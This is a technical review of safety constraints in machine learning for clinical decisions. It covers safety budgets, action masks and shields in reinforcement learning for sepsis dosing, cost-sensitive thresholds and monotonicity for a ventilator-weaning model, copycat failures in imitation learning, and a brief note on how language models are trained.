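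Unlike Jia and colleagues, Sootla and colleagues removed each component in turn. Without the changed reward, the agent behaved much like one with no safety training. Without the budget in the state, the double-pendulum agent stayed well below the limit but performed much worse, because it had no information about how much budget was left and had to be cautious all the time. Removing the budget from the state did little harm in the single-pendulum task, because all runs started from nearly the same position and so had similar budgets left at any given time. A developer who tested only that task could wrongly conclude that including the budget in the state was unnecessary.

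The penalty $n$ also needs tuning. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but at 10,000 and 100,000 the number rose again, probably because such large penalties make training numerically unstable.

Users can change the limit after training because it is only the starting value of a state feature. When tested with budgets of 40 and 80, policies trained with a budget of 60 worked about as well as policies trained for those budgets. A hospital could tighten its limit without retraining the model if training had covered similar budgets.

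The changed reward has a serious flaw when used for patients. Once the budget is negative, it stays negative, so the agent receives $-n$ at every step whatever it does, and nothing in the reward encourages good treatment. If the record ends when the patient dies, an earlier death even gives the agent a smaller total penalty. A sepsis model would have to keep the clinical reward after the budget runs out and subtract the safety penalty separately.

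### Putting the multiplier in the state, and scheduling the budget

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds the Lagrange multiplier to the state. It shows that some constrained problems have no fixed multiplier that reliably gives the right policy.

In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a point between them. From the middle it has to enter one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. The best policy chooses between its two options at random, which gives each place a third of the time. A fixed weight for each region can't produce this reliably:

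- If one region has a higher weight, the agent never visits the other in the long run.
- If both weights are equal and below the value of the middle, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the two regions.
- If both are equal and above that value, the agent settles in a region and stays there.
- If all three places have the same value, every policy scores equally, including policies that ignore a region.

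The remedy is to keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use and to include them in its state. When the agent neglects a region, that region's multiplier rises until the policy goes there. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the resulting behaviour meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its required level. The proof assumes that some policy meets all requirements by a margin. The guarantee holds only under continual updating, so it doesn't apply if developers stop the updates and deploy the last policy.

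A long-run guarantee gives little assurance for a patient with 18 treatment steps. A hospital could carry the multiplier over between patients, but then a patient's recommended dose would depend on how many sudden changes earlier patients had. Sootla and colleagues also argue that the multiplier is an indirect measure of risk, since the agent can track the accumulated cost directly.

The budget can also change during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced Simmer, which starts with a strict budget and gradually relaxes it to the target to reduce violations while the agent is still learning. In one version, a feedback controller like those used in heating systems sets the next budget from the gap between the planned budget and the measured cost. In another, a small Q-learning agent chooses whether to raise,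 keep or lower the budget.

The experiments suggest that scheduling can make training safer and more stable. An offline sepsis model gains nothing from safer exploration, because training it harms nobody. But one argument from the Simmer work still applies to it. The budget can matter even when the limit is only on the average. Two routes through a hazardous area may each be safe, but if they cross, a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed its limit, so it needs to track how much of its budget it has used.

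### Criticisms and extensions in 2026

Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that Sauté applies the same penalty however far the agent exceeds the budget, so an agent that is already over the limit learns little about how to do better. They add that a single value estimate combines the safety penalty with the task reward, so any change to the penalty makes that estimate obsolete.

They keep reward and cost separate and limit the expected excess over a budget $b$, where $C$ is the total cost of an episode:

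$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - b,\ 0)\right] \le 0$$

The excess is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the probability of going over budget is zero. The requirement is therefore mathematically as strict as Sauté's, but here the penalty grows with the excess. In practice, Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance, which makes the limit slightly looser.

In the driving task, adding the accumulated cost to the state did not help by itself. With a limit on the average, 33% of runs still went over budget. With a limit on the expected excess, 0.7% did, but the return fell from 36.8 to 30.1. A policy trained for many budgets at once had a return of 33.3 and went over budget in 9.4% of runs. Moghimi and Ávila Pires offer little theory to explain why their method works as well as it does.

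Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, extended the idea to tasks that never end, such as controlling a wireless transmitter. There, the aim is a high average reward per step with an average cost below a limit. An infinite penalty would be out of place, because the agent can make up for an early excess later. Their added feature $z$ is the accumulated violation, which can rise and fall, and the reward becomes:

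$$\tilde{r} = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$$

Here $z'$ is the violation after the action. The function $\Phi$ is a Huber potential, which is zero for negative $z$, curves upwards at first and then becomes a straight line with slope $\Lambda$:

$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ \Lambda z^2 / 2W & 0 < z \le W \\ \Lambda (z - W/2) & z > W \end{cases}$$

With $\Lambda = 10$ and $W = 4$, increasing a violation from 1 to 2 adds 3.75 points to the penalty, and increasing it from 6 to 7 adds 10. No unit adds more than 10, which keeps the values manageable.

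This resembles potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the best policy unchanged. Their result relies on the potential being zero after the last step. Here the intermediate terms also cancel, but the potential of the final violation remains, so the total is the original reward minus $\Phi(z_{\text{final}})$, which still gives the agent a reason to meet the limit.

Yu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, both the lost reward and the accumulated violation grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Under the same general assumptions, the best guarantee for earlier algorithms that were fast enough to use was $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the two guarantees are 1,000 and 10,000. The result applies to agents that learn by acting in a process with finitely many states, so it doesn't carry over directly to hospital records.

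*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) is closer to the sepsis problem because it covers offline learning. It also adds the remaining budget to the state, but uses that budget to decide which actions are permissible. The same action may be safe for a patient with most of the budget left and unsafe for one who has nearly used it up.

### Constraint costs on sepsis data

Yan et al. tested constraint costs on 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), chooses continuous doses of fluid and vasopressor, so it avoids the wide gap that discrete dose levels leave below the top level. The state has 13 measurements that change over time, and the reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score.

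The method has two kinds of limit. The first covers the patient's condition: oxygen saturation should be at least 92%, and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The second covers unfamiliar situations. A classifier called the guardian learns which combinations of patient condition and dose the records cover. Any other combination incurs a constraint cost, and the expected total must stay below a limit. Because the guardian checks conditions as well as doses, it also discourages a series of ordinary doses that leads to a condition doctors rarely saw.

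Yan et al. learned a model of how patients respond and used CPO to find the best policy within the limits. They tested both CPO and TRPO, each with and without the guardian. TRPO is the algorithm CPO extends, and it has no limits on the patient's condition.

| Version | Agreement with doctors | Vasopressor change score | Estimated mortality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.004% | 48.1 | Not available | 7.4 |
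| Limits on condition only | 0.004% | 50.5 | Not available | 7.7 |
| Guardian only | 57.1% | 1.24 | 2.3% | 112.3 |
| Both | 54.9% | 4.34 | 1.4% | 111.0 |
| Doctors | – | 4.34 | 6.3% | 73.5 |

The guardian accounted for most of the improvement. With only the limits on oxygen and urine output, the policy spent less time in unsafe conditions, but its choices almost never matched the doctors' and it changed vasopressor doses wildly. Limiting a predicted cost helps little once the policy reaches situations where the predictions are unreliable.

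The full method's dose-change score equals the doctors', although nobody set a limit on dose changes. This suggests that keeping a policy close to the records can prevent most erratic dosing. The score is weaker evidence about sudden changes because it summarises many steps.

The estimated 78% fall in mortality is not credible as a forecast. Estimated mortality under doctors' treatment is 6.3%, but mortality was about 23% among the patients behind the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, who came from the same database. The policies' results also come from simulated treatment, not from patients who received the recommended doses.

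The limits apply only to the four-hour steps, so oxygen saturation could fall and recover between steps without any cost. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tightens the limits at decision times enough to keep the patient safe between decisions with high probability. Its policy also chooses when to reassess the patient, which was safer and more effective in the paper's experiments than reassessing at equal intervals.

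### Learning the limit from doctors

All these methods need someone to write down the constraint cost. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, argue that this is often impossible, because a dose that is dangerous for one patient may be tolerable for another. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning instead infers the constraint from what experts do. If experts avoid an action that would earn a high reward, the action probably violates a constraint.

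Fang and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy with continuous doses. Vasopressor changes of more than 0.75 mcg/kg/min made up 21% of its recommendations, compared with 2.45% for doctors. They then learned a constraint from two sets of treatment sequences. The first was the doctors' records, which they treated as safe. The second was artificial sequences from a model trained to imitate both the treatments and the patients' responses, some of which go beyond what doctors would do.

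A network $\zeta$ estimates how acceptable each step is, and the constraint cost is $1 - \zeta$. Training raises $\zeta$ on the doctors' sequences and lowers it on the artificial ones. If $\zeta$ is 0.95 for a gradual reduction and 0.1 for an abrupt stop, their costs are 0.05 and 0.9. The network is a transformer that takes the whole treatment history as input, so it can detect a sudden change without a hand-made feature for the previous dose. The learned cost then goes into an ordinary constrained reinforcement-learning problem.

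With this constraint, the share of excessive doses and sudden changes fell to zero. The doctors' own rate was higher, so the policy also avoided large changes that doctors had sometimes judged necessary. R0 requires doses close to clinician practice, so a policy can fail to meet it by being too cautious.

A learned constraint is also hard to defend in a safety case. It treats every recorded decision as acceptable, including mistakes, and it may penalise a treatment that doctors avoided only because it was unavailable or rarely needed. Clinicians can argue about a limit of 0.75, but they can't inspect a network's cost in the same way. Learned constraints may work best as a source of possible limits that clinicians then examine and write down.

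### Forbidding large changes outright

The simplest alternative is to forbid any action that changes the dose by more than a set amount. If $v_{\text{prev}}$ is the dose the patient is receiving, the permitted actions and the policy are:

$$A(v_{\text{prev}}) = \{a : |v(a) - v_{\text{prev}}| \le 0.75\}, \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(v_{\text{prev}})} Q(s,a)$$

This is an action mask. At the median doses, it removes only two moves, from no vasopressor to the top dose and back. It needs no retraining and no estimate of harm. Measured against the dose each patient actually received, it would leave no patient with a large recommended change. For the hazard exactly as Jia and colleagues defined it, a mask therefore gives a stronger guarantee than their modified policy.

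The mask has the same flaws as the 0.75 limit, which still permits a move from level 1 to level 4. A stricter limit of 0.5 would be worse, because the smallest step between the top dose and any other level is 0.516. A patient at the median top dose could never move to a lower one, and nobody at a lower median dose could reach the top. Finer dose levels would solve this.

Fang and colleagues object that a simple threshold ignores differences between patients. Like the penalty of 30, a mask would block a jump in dose that improves the chance of survival for the rapidly declining patient in the earlier example. This is less serious in an advisory system, where the doctor can still order the larger dose.

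### What masks and shields need to know

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to block unsafe actions. Masking removes them before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose, then substitutes a safe action if the choice is unsafe. The substitute may be random or come from a backup controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice. If the policy recommends a vasopressor dose of 0.8 for a patient currently on none, projection would give 0.75, the closest safe dose, while a backup controller might give 0.1. Researchers often call a system that checks actions in this way a "shield".

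All three can guarantee that a system never leaves a set of safe states. The proof works by induction. The system starts in a safe state, and the shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one permissible action. The guarantee requires a model that covers everything the system might do. Krasowski and colleagues write that their approach cannot be used without such a model.

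The model for the dose-change rule is trivial, because the next "previous dose" is the dose just given. Nobody has such a model for the patient's blood pressure. A mask can therefore guarantee that the recommended dose never jumps, but not that blood pressure never collapses. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off in robotics, where rigorous filters need either a lot of computation or substantial knowledge of the system.

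| Method | What it can guarantee | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No particular rate of violations | A weight for the penalty |
| Limit on the average | The average over all patients, if the estimates are right | A limit and an accurate estimate of the total cost |
| Safety budget | Each patient's total, if training finds the best policy and the penalty is infinite | The remaining budget in the state, and a policy that can always meet the limit |
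| Mask on dose changes | No recommended change above the limit | The current dose |
| Shield on the patient's condition | The patient stays in a safe condition | A model that covers every possible response |

### When training is still worthwhile

A mask applied only after training can lead to poor decisions, because the Q-values were learned as if the forbidden actions would be available later. In the example from the previous section, giving no drug in window 3 was worth 9.9 because the agent could then jump to the top dose in window 4, while starting level 2 early was worth 9. With a mask added after training, the policy still gives no drug in window 3, but it cannot make the jump in window 4 and has to increase the dose gradually, so the true value of its choice is 7.92.

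Developers can correct this by putting the mask in the training target as well:

$$Q_{\text{target}} = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in A(v(a))} Q(s',a')$$

The dose just given, $v(a)$, determines which actions are permissible next. The agent now assigns a value of 7.92 to giving no drug and starts level 2 early. This only works if the state includes the previous dose, so the feature that Jia and colleagues added is still necessary, but their penalty on large changes is not.

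Robotics gives another reason to train with the safety rule. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) notes that shields can cause sudden braking or aggressive steering when they intervene. A medical shield that stopped a drug whenever blood pressure rose too high could itself cause the sudden drop in dose that R0 is meant to prevent.

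Training an agent to need fewer interventions can be difficult. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty for triggering the safety check improved performance when agents balanced a pendulum and a small drone. Thumm and colleagues found the penalty hard to set in a navigation task. At 0.01 it had no effect, and at 0.1 the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else and did its task badly. They had more success checking the agent's plan in advance and replacing it before an emergency stop became necessary, which resulted in no safety violations and few interventions.

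Training is also still needed when a requirement has legitimate exceptions or depends on how the patient responds. A list of forbidden doses cannot express "keep oxygen saturation above 92%", because the same dose may achieve this in one patient but not in another. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Zhang and Mi did in their sepsis model.

Developers who use a mask should record how often it changes the recommendation. Frequent changes mean that the network has not learned to treat patients within the rule. A mask would hide every large change that the original sepsis policy recommended, and the affected patients would receive the network's next choice, which may also come from poor estimates.

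## What carries over to supervised and unsupervised models

Many hospital models make one prediction at a time, such as whether a patient can breathe without a ventilator, rather than choosing a series of treatments. A doctor decides what to do about each prediction. Engineers can run the same hazard analysis on these models and derive requirements from it. They can build some of those requirements into training, but not the ones that concern a sequence of decisions.

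### What Jia claims

Jia writes at the end of the sepsis chapter that there is no evidence the method would work outside healthcare. Jia has more confidence in applying it to other reinforcement-learning models that recommend treatments, but considers testing it on other kinds of model a major undertaking beyond the thesis. In the final chapter, Jia is slightly more optimistic and expects the method to generalise well to other healthcare uses of deep reinforcement learning, but reports no evidence about unsupervised learning. All the case studies use tables of patient data from MIMIC-III, so the method is also untested on images and free text.

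The thesis includes a supervised model, but Jia used explanation methods for it instead of adding a safety feature or a safety penalty. The thesis therefore does not show whether the two changes made to the sepsis model would work in a supervised model.

### Comparing the parts

A supervised model learns from examples, each of which pairs some input features $x$ with a correct answer $y$. Training minimises the average loss over $N$ examples:

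$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\ y_i\big)$$

| Reinforcement learning | Supervised learning | Consequence for a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| State, which the agent's actions change | Input features, which the model's outputs do not change during training | Designers can add a feature, but the model does not learn how its outputs affect later inputs |
| Reward, added up over time | No equivalent | A later harm cannot lower the value of an earlier output |
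| Training loss | Training loss | Designers can add a penalty |
| Constraint cost, added up over a record | Limit on an error rate | The limit covers single predictions |
| Action mask | Rule applied to the output | The rule works in the same way |

A penalty on dose changes is easier to use in a supervised network that predicts the dose a doctor would give as a continuous number $\hat v$ than in the sepsis model. The penalty $\lambda \max(|\hat v - v_{\text{prev}}| - 0.75,\ 0)$ has a gradient whenever the change exceeds the limit, because there is no argmax over five dose levels. If a doctor raised the dose from 0 to 1.0, the sum of the squared error and the penalty is lowest at a prediction of $1.0 - \lambda/2$. A weight of 0.2 lowers the prediction to 0.9, and a weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.75.

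Shuffling the examples doesn't change the average loss, so the loss can't penalise a bad order of predictions unless each example's features include the relevant history. Even then, it doesn't measure what happens to the patient after each prediction.

### Unequal error costs

Supervised models are well suited to requirements about which mistakes are worse. Every hour, Jia's supervised model predicts whether a patient on a mechanical ventilator still needs it or is ready for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube. Removing the tube too early can mean having to put it back in, with a higher risk of death, while removing it too late exposes the patient to lung infection and other complications.

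Let $p$ be the probability that the patient still needs the ventilator, $C_{\text{early}}$ the cost of removing the tube too early and $C_{\text{late}}$ the cost of an unnecessary wait. Waiting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{late}}$, and removing the tube has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{early}}$. Waiting is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher, which gives a threshold for $p$:

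$$p \ge p^* = \frac{C_{\text{late}}}{C_{\text{late}} + C_{\text{early}}}$$

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a general formula for the threshold that allows correct decisions to have costs too. If removing the tube too early is four times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, a patient should stay on the ventilator when the probability that they still need it is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A patient with a 30% chance of still needing it should therefore stay on it, although they are probably ready to come off. Removing the tube has an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for waiting.

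Jia used a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad if the network's outputs are accurate probabilities. For one patient the output was 0.93, so the network recommended continued ventilation. Jia generated four altered versions of this patient's record that reversed the recommendation, with outputs of 0.44, 0.17, 0.36 and 0.46. At a threshold of 0.2, only the version with 0.17 would count as ready to come off ventilation.

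Developers can also keep the threshold at 0.5 and change the training data. Elkan proves that they should then multiply the number of negative examples, or their weight in the loss, by $p^*/(1-p^*)$. Here the negative examples are patients who are ready, and the factor is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. But Elkan finds that changing the balance of examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold to the predicted probabilities. A threshold also suits a safety case better, because clinicians can see the number and change it without retraining the model. However, this approach requires accurate probabilities, which some classifiers don't provide.

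Weights that developers add for other reasons can work against the safety requirement. Jia weighted the loss because one outcome was more common than the other. Suppose patients are ready to have the tube removed in 10% of the recorded hours, and developers give those hours nine times the weight to balance the two classes. If $p$ is the probability that a patient still needs the tube, a well-trained network would output $p/(p + 9(1-p))$, which reaches 0.5 only when $p$ is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it would recommend removing the tube from a patient with an 85% chance of still needing it. The percentages are invented, but the effect is general. Developers who balance their classes therefore have to convert the outputs back to probabilities before they apply a safety threshold.

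The harm from an error can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit-card fraud, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. In intensive care, reinserting a breathing tube is more dangerous in a patient with a difficult airway, so that patient should have a lower threshold. This approach requires only an agreed ratio of harms, not a reward or a sequence of decisions.

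### Monotonicity and robustness

A monotonicity constraint requires the output to move in only one direction as a chosen feature increases while the other features stay the same. For example, if a patient needs a higher concentration of oxygen, the predicted probability of still needing the ventilator must not fall.

Designers can add a penalty to the loss wherever the slope has the wrong sign:

$$\lambda \max\left(0,\ -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

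This discourages violations for the patients in the training data but guarantees nothing for others. Designers can get a guarantee by restricting the network itself. With one hidden layer, the output before the final sigmoid and its slope are:

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k\,\sigma(w_k \cdot x + b_k), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k v_k\,\sigma'(w_k \cdot x + b_k)\,w_{kj}$$

The activation function $\sigma$ never decreases, so $\sigma'$ is never negative. If every $v_k$ and every weight $w_{kj}$ on feature $j$ is also zero or positive, the slope can't be negative for any patient. This guarantee is as strong as an action mask's, and it holds even where confounding reverses the trend in the records. The constraint suits only features whose effect has one clear direction. Blood pressure would be a poor choice, since both very low and very high values are dangerous.

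A monotonicity constraint is a partial specification: engineers write down the properties they can state and leave the rest to the data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, consider this workable because nobody can specify everything a learned component should do. For instance, there is no complete definition of "pedestrian". Labels are also unreliable. In one experiment they cite, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, were only 81% consistent on average.

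Robustness terms, such as the spatial penalty that CAPS uses in robotics, carry over with almost no change. It is harder to specify how large a change in the inputs the model must withstand. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of robustness. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) avoids needing one by attaching explicit operating conditions, such as a level of sensor noise, to each performance requirement. For example, a ventilator model might have to recognise 95% of patients who are not ready even when oxygen-saturation readings are wrong by up to 2 percentage points.

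### Turning a sequence into an error rate

Imrie and colleagues judge a reinforcement-learning agent by its sequences of actions. For a supervised detector, engineers instead work out how many false alarms and missed detections the system can tolerate. Two case studies from 2025 show how to do this when the hazard develops over time.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The system may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. A neural network examines 12 images of each sign, and a separate rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability $p_{\text{miss}}$, the probability of failure is:

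$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p_{\text{miss}}^{\,i}\,(1-p_{\text{miss}})^{12-i}$$

At a miss rate of 0.1, this is about 0.00005, a quarter of the limit, so Pai requires the network to miss no more than 10% of images. The network only has to meet an ordinary error rate, and the rule outside it handles the sequence.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful for consecutive images of the same sign. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image. Those signs alone cause failures in 0.001 of cases, five times the limit, yet they raise the miss rate per image by only about 0.001. A test of single images would hardly detect the problem, so the verification team has to test whole sequences.

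In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) defined safety requirements for a network that finds lane markings for automatic steering. The error in the car's estimated position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. Their template for a component requirement includes the operating context, metric, acceptable value, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence, whereas R0, the sepsis requirement, includes only a metric and a comparison with doctors. They derived limits for the network from the component requirements: accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995.

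The accuracy figure of 0.889 is hard to justify. Shahbeigi and colleagues assumed that each error makes the next one more likely, by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and calculated that the initial error rate must be below 0.027. Multiplying 143 such probabilities reproduces the 0.027 limit, but the probabilities rise above 1 after about 75 frames. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted error rate to about 0.24. The researchers chose an accuracy of 0.889, an error rate of 0.111, as a practical compromise that allowed for other safeguards and validation results. The permitted error rate depends heavily on how errors in neighbouring frames are related, which accuracy does not measure.

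The limit on the average squared position error is given as "0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square metres. An average of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is over the original limit.

Requirements about consequences also need assumptions about everything outside the model. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a standard formula from requirements engineering:

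$$D, S \models R$$

If the assumptions about the environment $D$ hold and the machine meets its specification $S$, the requirement $R$ must also hold. For example, a car with automatic braking can stop safely at a crossing if the crossing is visible and the car detects it and brakes correctly. A ventilator model can meet its specification, but patients can still come to harm if doctors don't respond to its predictions as the engineers assumed. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn some of these consequences from recorded outcomes, but with a supervised model, engineers have to write them into $D$ and check them separately.

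### Feeding in the previous output

One workaround is to give a supervised model the previous dose as a feature and penalise large changes from it. This works for a limit on the change in a single step, since the previous and recommended doses are both available and the penalty has a gradient. But the model doesn't learn to start a drug early to avoid a jump later, because the later penalty doesn't affect how it learns the earlier decision. It may also learn to repeat the previous dose.

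Behavioural cloning is supervised learning that imitates an expert's recorded actions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which the model learns to repeat the expert's previous action. The paper suggests that this happens when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can easily work out the previous action from its inputs. In its driving example, a car waits and then moves off. Repeating the previous action predicts every action correctly except the one where the driver presses the throttle, so a car that followed this policy would never move.

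Vasopressor records probably meet both conditions. Suppose doctors leave the dose unchanged in 90 of 100 windows. A model that copies the last dose is right 90% of the time, so a model that bases the dose on the patient's condition looks worse if it is right 85% of the time. Copying also produces no sudden changes, so it would pass the test for R0. Yet if the copying model controlled the doses, a patient who started without the drug would never receive it. If a doctor stayed in control, the model would recommend whatever dose the patient was already on, even when it urgently needed to change.

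Experiments have found this failure repeatedly:

- *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified the broader problem, in which an imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's decisions but does not cause them.
- *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier studies in which imitators with access to past observations did worse than those with only the current one. It adds that imitators commonly recover past actions from the observations even when designers leave those actions out.
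- *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports that copycat models have low errors on both training and validation data but perform poorly when they act. In its example, a copycat car brakes late for a pedestrian or doesn't brake at all.

Held-out records can therefore fail to reveal the fault, and a hospital can't safely let the model act to find out.

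Several remedies conflict with the safety requirement. The 2020 copycat paper trains the model to ignore the previous action, but a limit on dose changes can't be applied without it. Designers could keep the previous dose out of the network and apply the limit to its output as a separate rule. The keyframe method gives more weight to moments when the expert changes action. If the ten windows with a dose change each have nine times the normal weight, a model that copies the previous dose is wrong on half of the total weight instead of a tenth. The extra weight also pushes the model towards changing the dose, so designers should penalise only changes above the limit. A CAPS-style penalty on every change would encourage copying again.

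Other remedies need something that hospital records can't supply. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the 2019 work trains policies for different possible sets of causes, then uses targeted interventions to find the right set, and had been tested only in fairly simple synthetic settings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs no further help from the expert, and in two simulated control tasks it performed nearly as well as a model whose misleading inputs the researchers had removed by hand. But it requires control over the starting state, and nobody can choose a patient's condition for an experiment. *GABRIL* (2025) needs records of where human experts look, which it uses to steer the model towards relevant parts of an image.

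The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each form of the problem has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another form. The general remedy is to keep asking the expert what to do in situations the model itself reaches, which is expensive. More data doesn't always help. For example, in one robot-control design the paper discusses, copying an input solves the training problem exactly.

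### The ventilator model: explanation as evidence

Jia's ventilator model is a convolutional neural network with 25 input features. Its data come from 2,299 hospital admissions, 231 of which form the test set. The safety requirement is that the prediction of readiness should be "timely". Like R0, this requirement has no threshold. Jia used three explanation methods to support the claim that the model meets it.

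Influential instances are training examples with a strong effect on a prediction. An influence function estimates how the error on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ would change if a training example $z$ counted slightly more, without retraining the model:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Jia was deciding whether to include patients whose extubation had failed, meaning that doctors had to put the tube back within 48 hours. Jia trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test case on which the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples for this case came from failed extubations, and Jia excluded all 249 patients whose extubation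 had failed.

This changed the model but does not enforce the requirement. The evidence is also weak because it comes from one test case. If failed extubations made up about a tenth of the training examples, three or more would appear among the 15 by chance roughly one time in six.

A more serious drawback of the exclusion is that the test set doesn't contain these patients either, because Jia removed them before dividing the data. The reported accuracy of 86% therefore leaves out the patients in whom the hazard occurred. Developers could instead keep these patients and relabel the hours before the failed extubation as "not ready", since the failure suggests that they weren't ready.

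Feature importance gives evidence about the model without changing it. Jia used DeepLIFT, which scores each feature by how much it moves the output away from a reference case. The patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure scored highest. Age, gender and ethnicity scored near zero. Jia found that this ranking agreed with clinical expectations.

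A plausible ranking doesn't rule out that the network is copying doctors' decisions. Doctors choose the ventilator mode, and they may switch to one that supports spontaneous breathing because they already plan to remove the tube. The network could then be predicting their next step from their previous one. The scores also depend on the reference case. Jia's reference case had the minimum value of every feature, so any feature already at its minimum scores zero. For the patient with an output of 0.93, the rate of spontaneous breaths was zero and so was its score, although two of the four altered records raised that rate.

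Those altered records are counterfactuals, versions of a case that differ as little as possible from the original but reverse the prediction. Each changed at least five features. Jia took this as evidence of robustness, because no single wrong reading had reversed the recommendation, but acknowledged that one patient is not enough. The search also finds only some of the ways to reverse a prediction. Developers could test for single points of failure more directly by varying each feature on its own, starting with patients whose outputs are close to the threshold.

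Counterfactuals can also reveal possible violations of a monotonicity constraint. In one altered record, the prediction changed to "ready" even though the patient was breathing faster and had less oxygen in the blood, both of which are usually bad signs. Other changes, including a successful breathing trial, probably explain the reversal. But when Jia raised only the blood oxygen in another altered record, from 118 to 124, the predicted need for the ventilator rose from 0.168 to 0.169. A monotonicity constraint on that feature would have prevented even this tiny increase, whereas the counterfactual only reveals it.

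Explanation methods also affected the choice of model. Jia preferred the neural network to logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, because the network performed better, and relied on explanations to make up for its opacity. The network's accuracy was 86%, against 82% for logistic regression. The gap looks larger in the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of how well a model ranks patients, at 0.94 against 0.83. However, the reported AUC of each of the five alternative models is within 0.01 of its recall. This would happen if their AUCs were calculated from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, which would bias the comparison towards the neural network.

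Jia calls the safety argument incomplete and says it should not be taken as enough to justify clinical use. Jia expects the approach to generalise to other supervised models that use tabular data, but sees no obvious way to extend it to reinforcement or unsupervised learning.

### Unsupervised models

An unsupervised model has features and a loss but no correct answers, so there are no false alarms or missed cases to assign costs to. Whether the model's grouping of similar patients is dangerous depends entirely on how people use it, so the hazard analysis has to start from that use.

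Some requirements can still affect training. For example, a designer might require the AI Clinician's clustering to separate patients with different previous doses. The previous dose is only one of 48 standardised features, so it has too little weight to do this. If it were multiplied by 5, a three-standard-deviation difference in dose would add 225 to the squared distance between two patients, instead of 9. The average squared distance between random patients would be 144, so patients with very different doses would usually end up in different clusters.

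Jia's third case study comes closest to unsupervised learning. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of statistical dependencies, to study why patients missed a heart drug after chest surgery. Jia counts this as supervised learning, although learning the structure of such a network doesn't require a designated correct answer. Jia used the network to check a hazard analysis against hospital data and did not derive safety requirements for the network itself, so the case study provides no evidence that such requirements can shape an unsupervised model.

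## Language models trained only partly by reinforcement learning

The language models behind chatbots learn mostly without reinforcement learning. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. They then train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning). Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make preferred responses more likely. Only this last stage has a reward, so designers usually add a penalty or a constraint cost there, after the model has already formed habits from the text it learned to predict.

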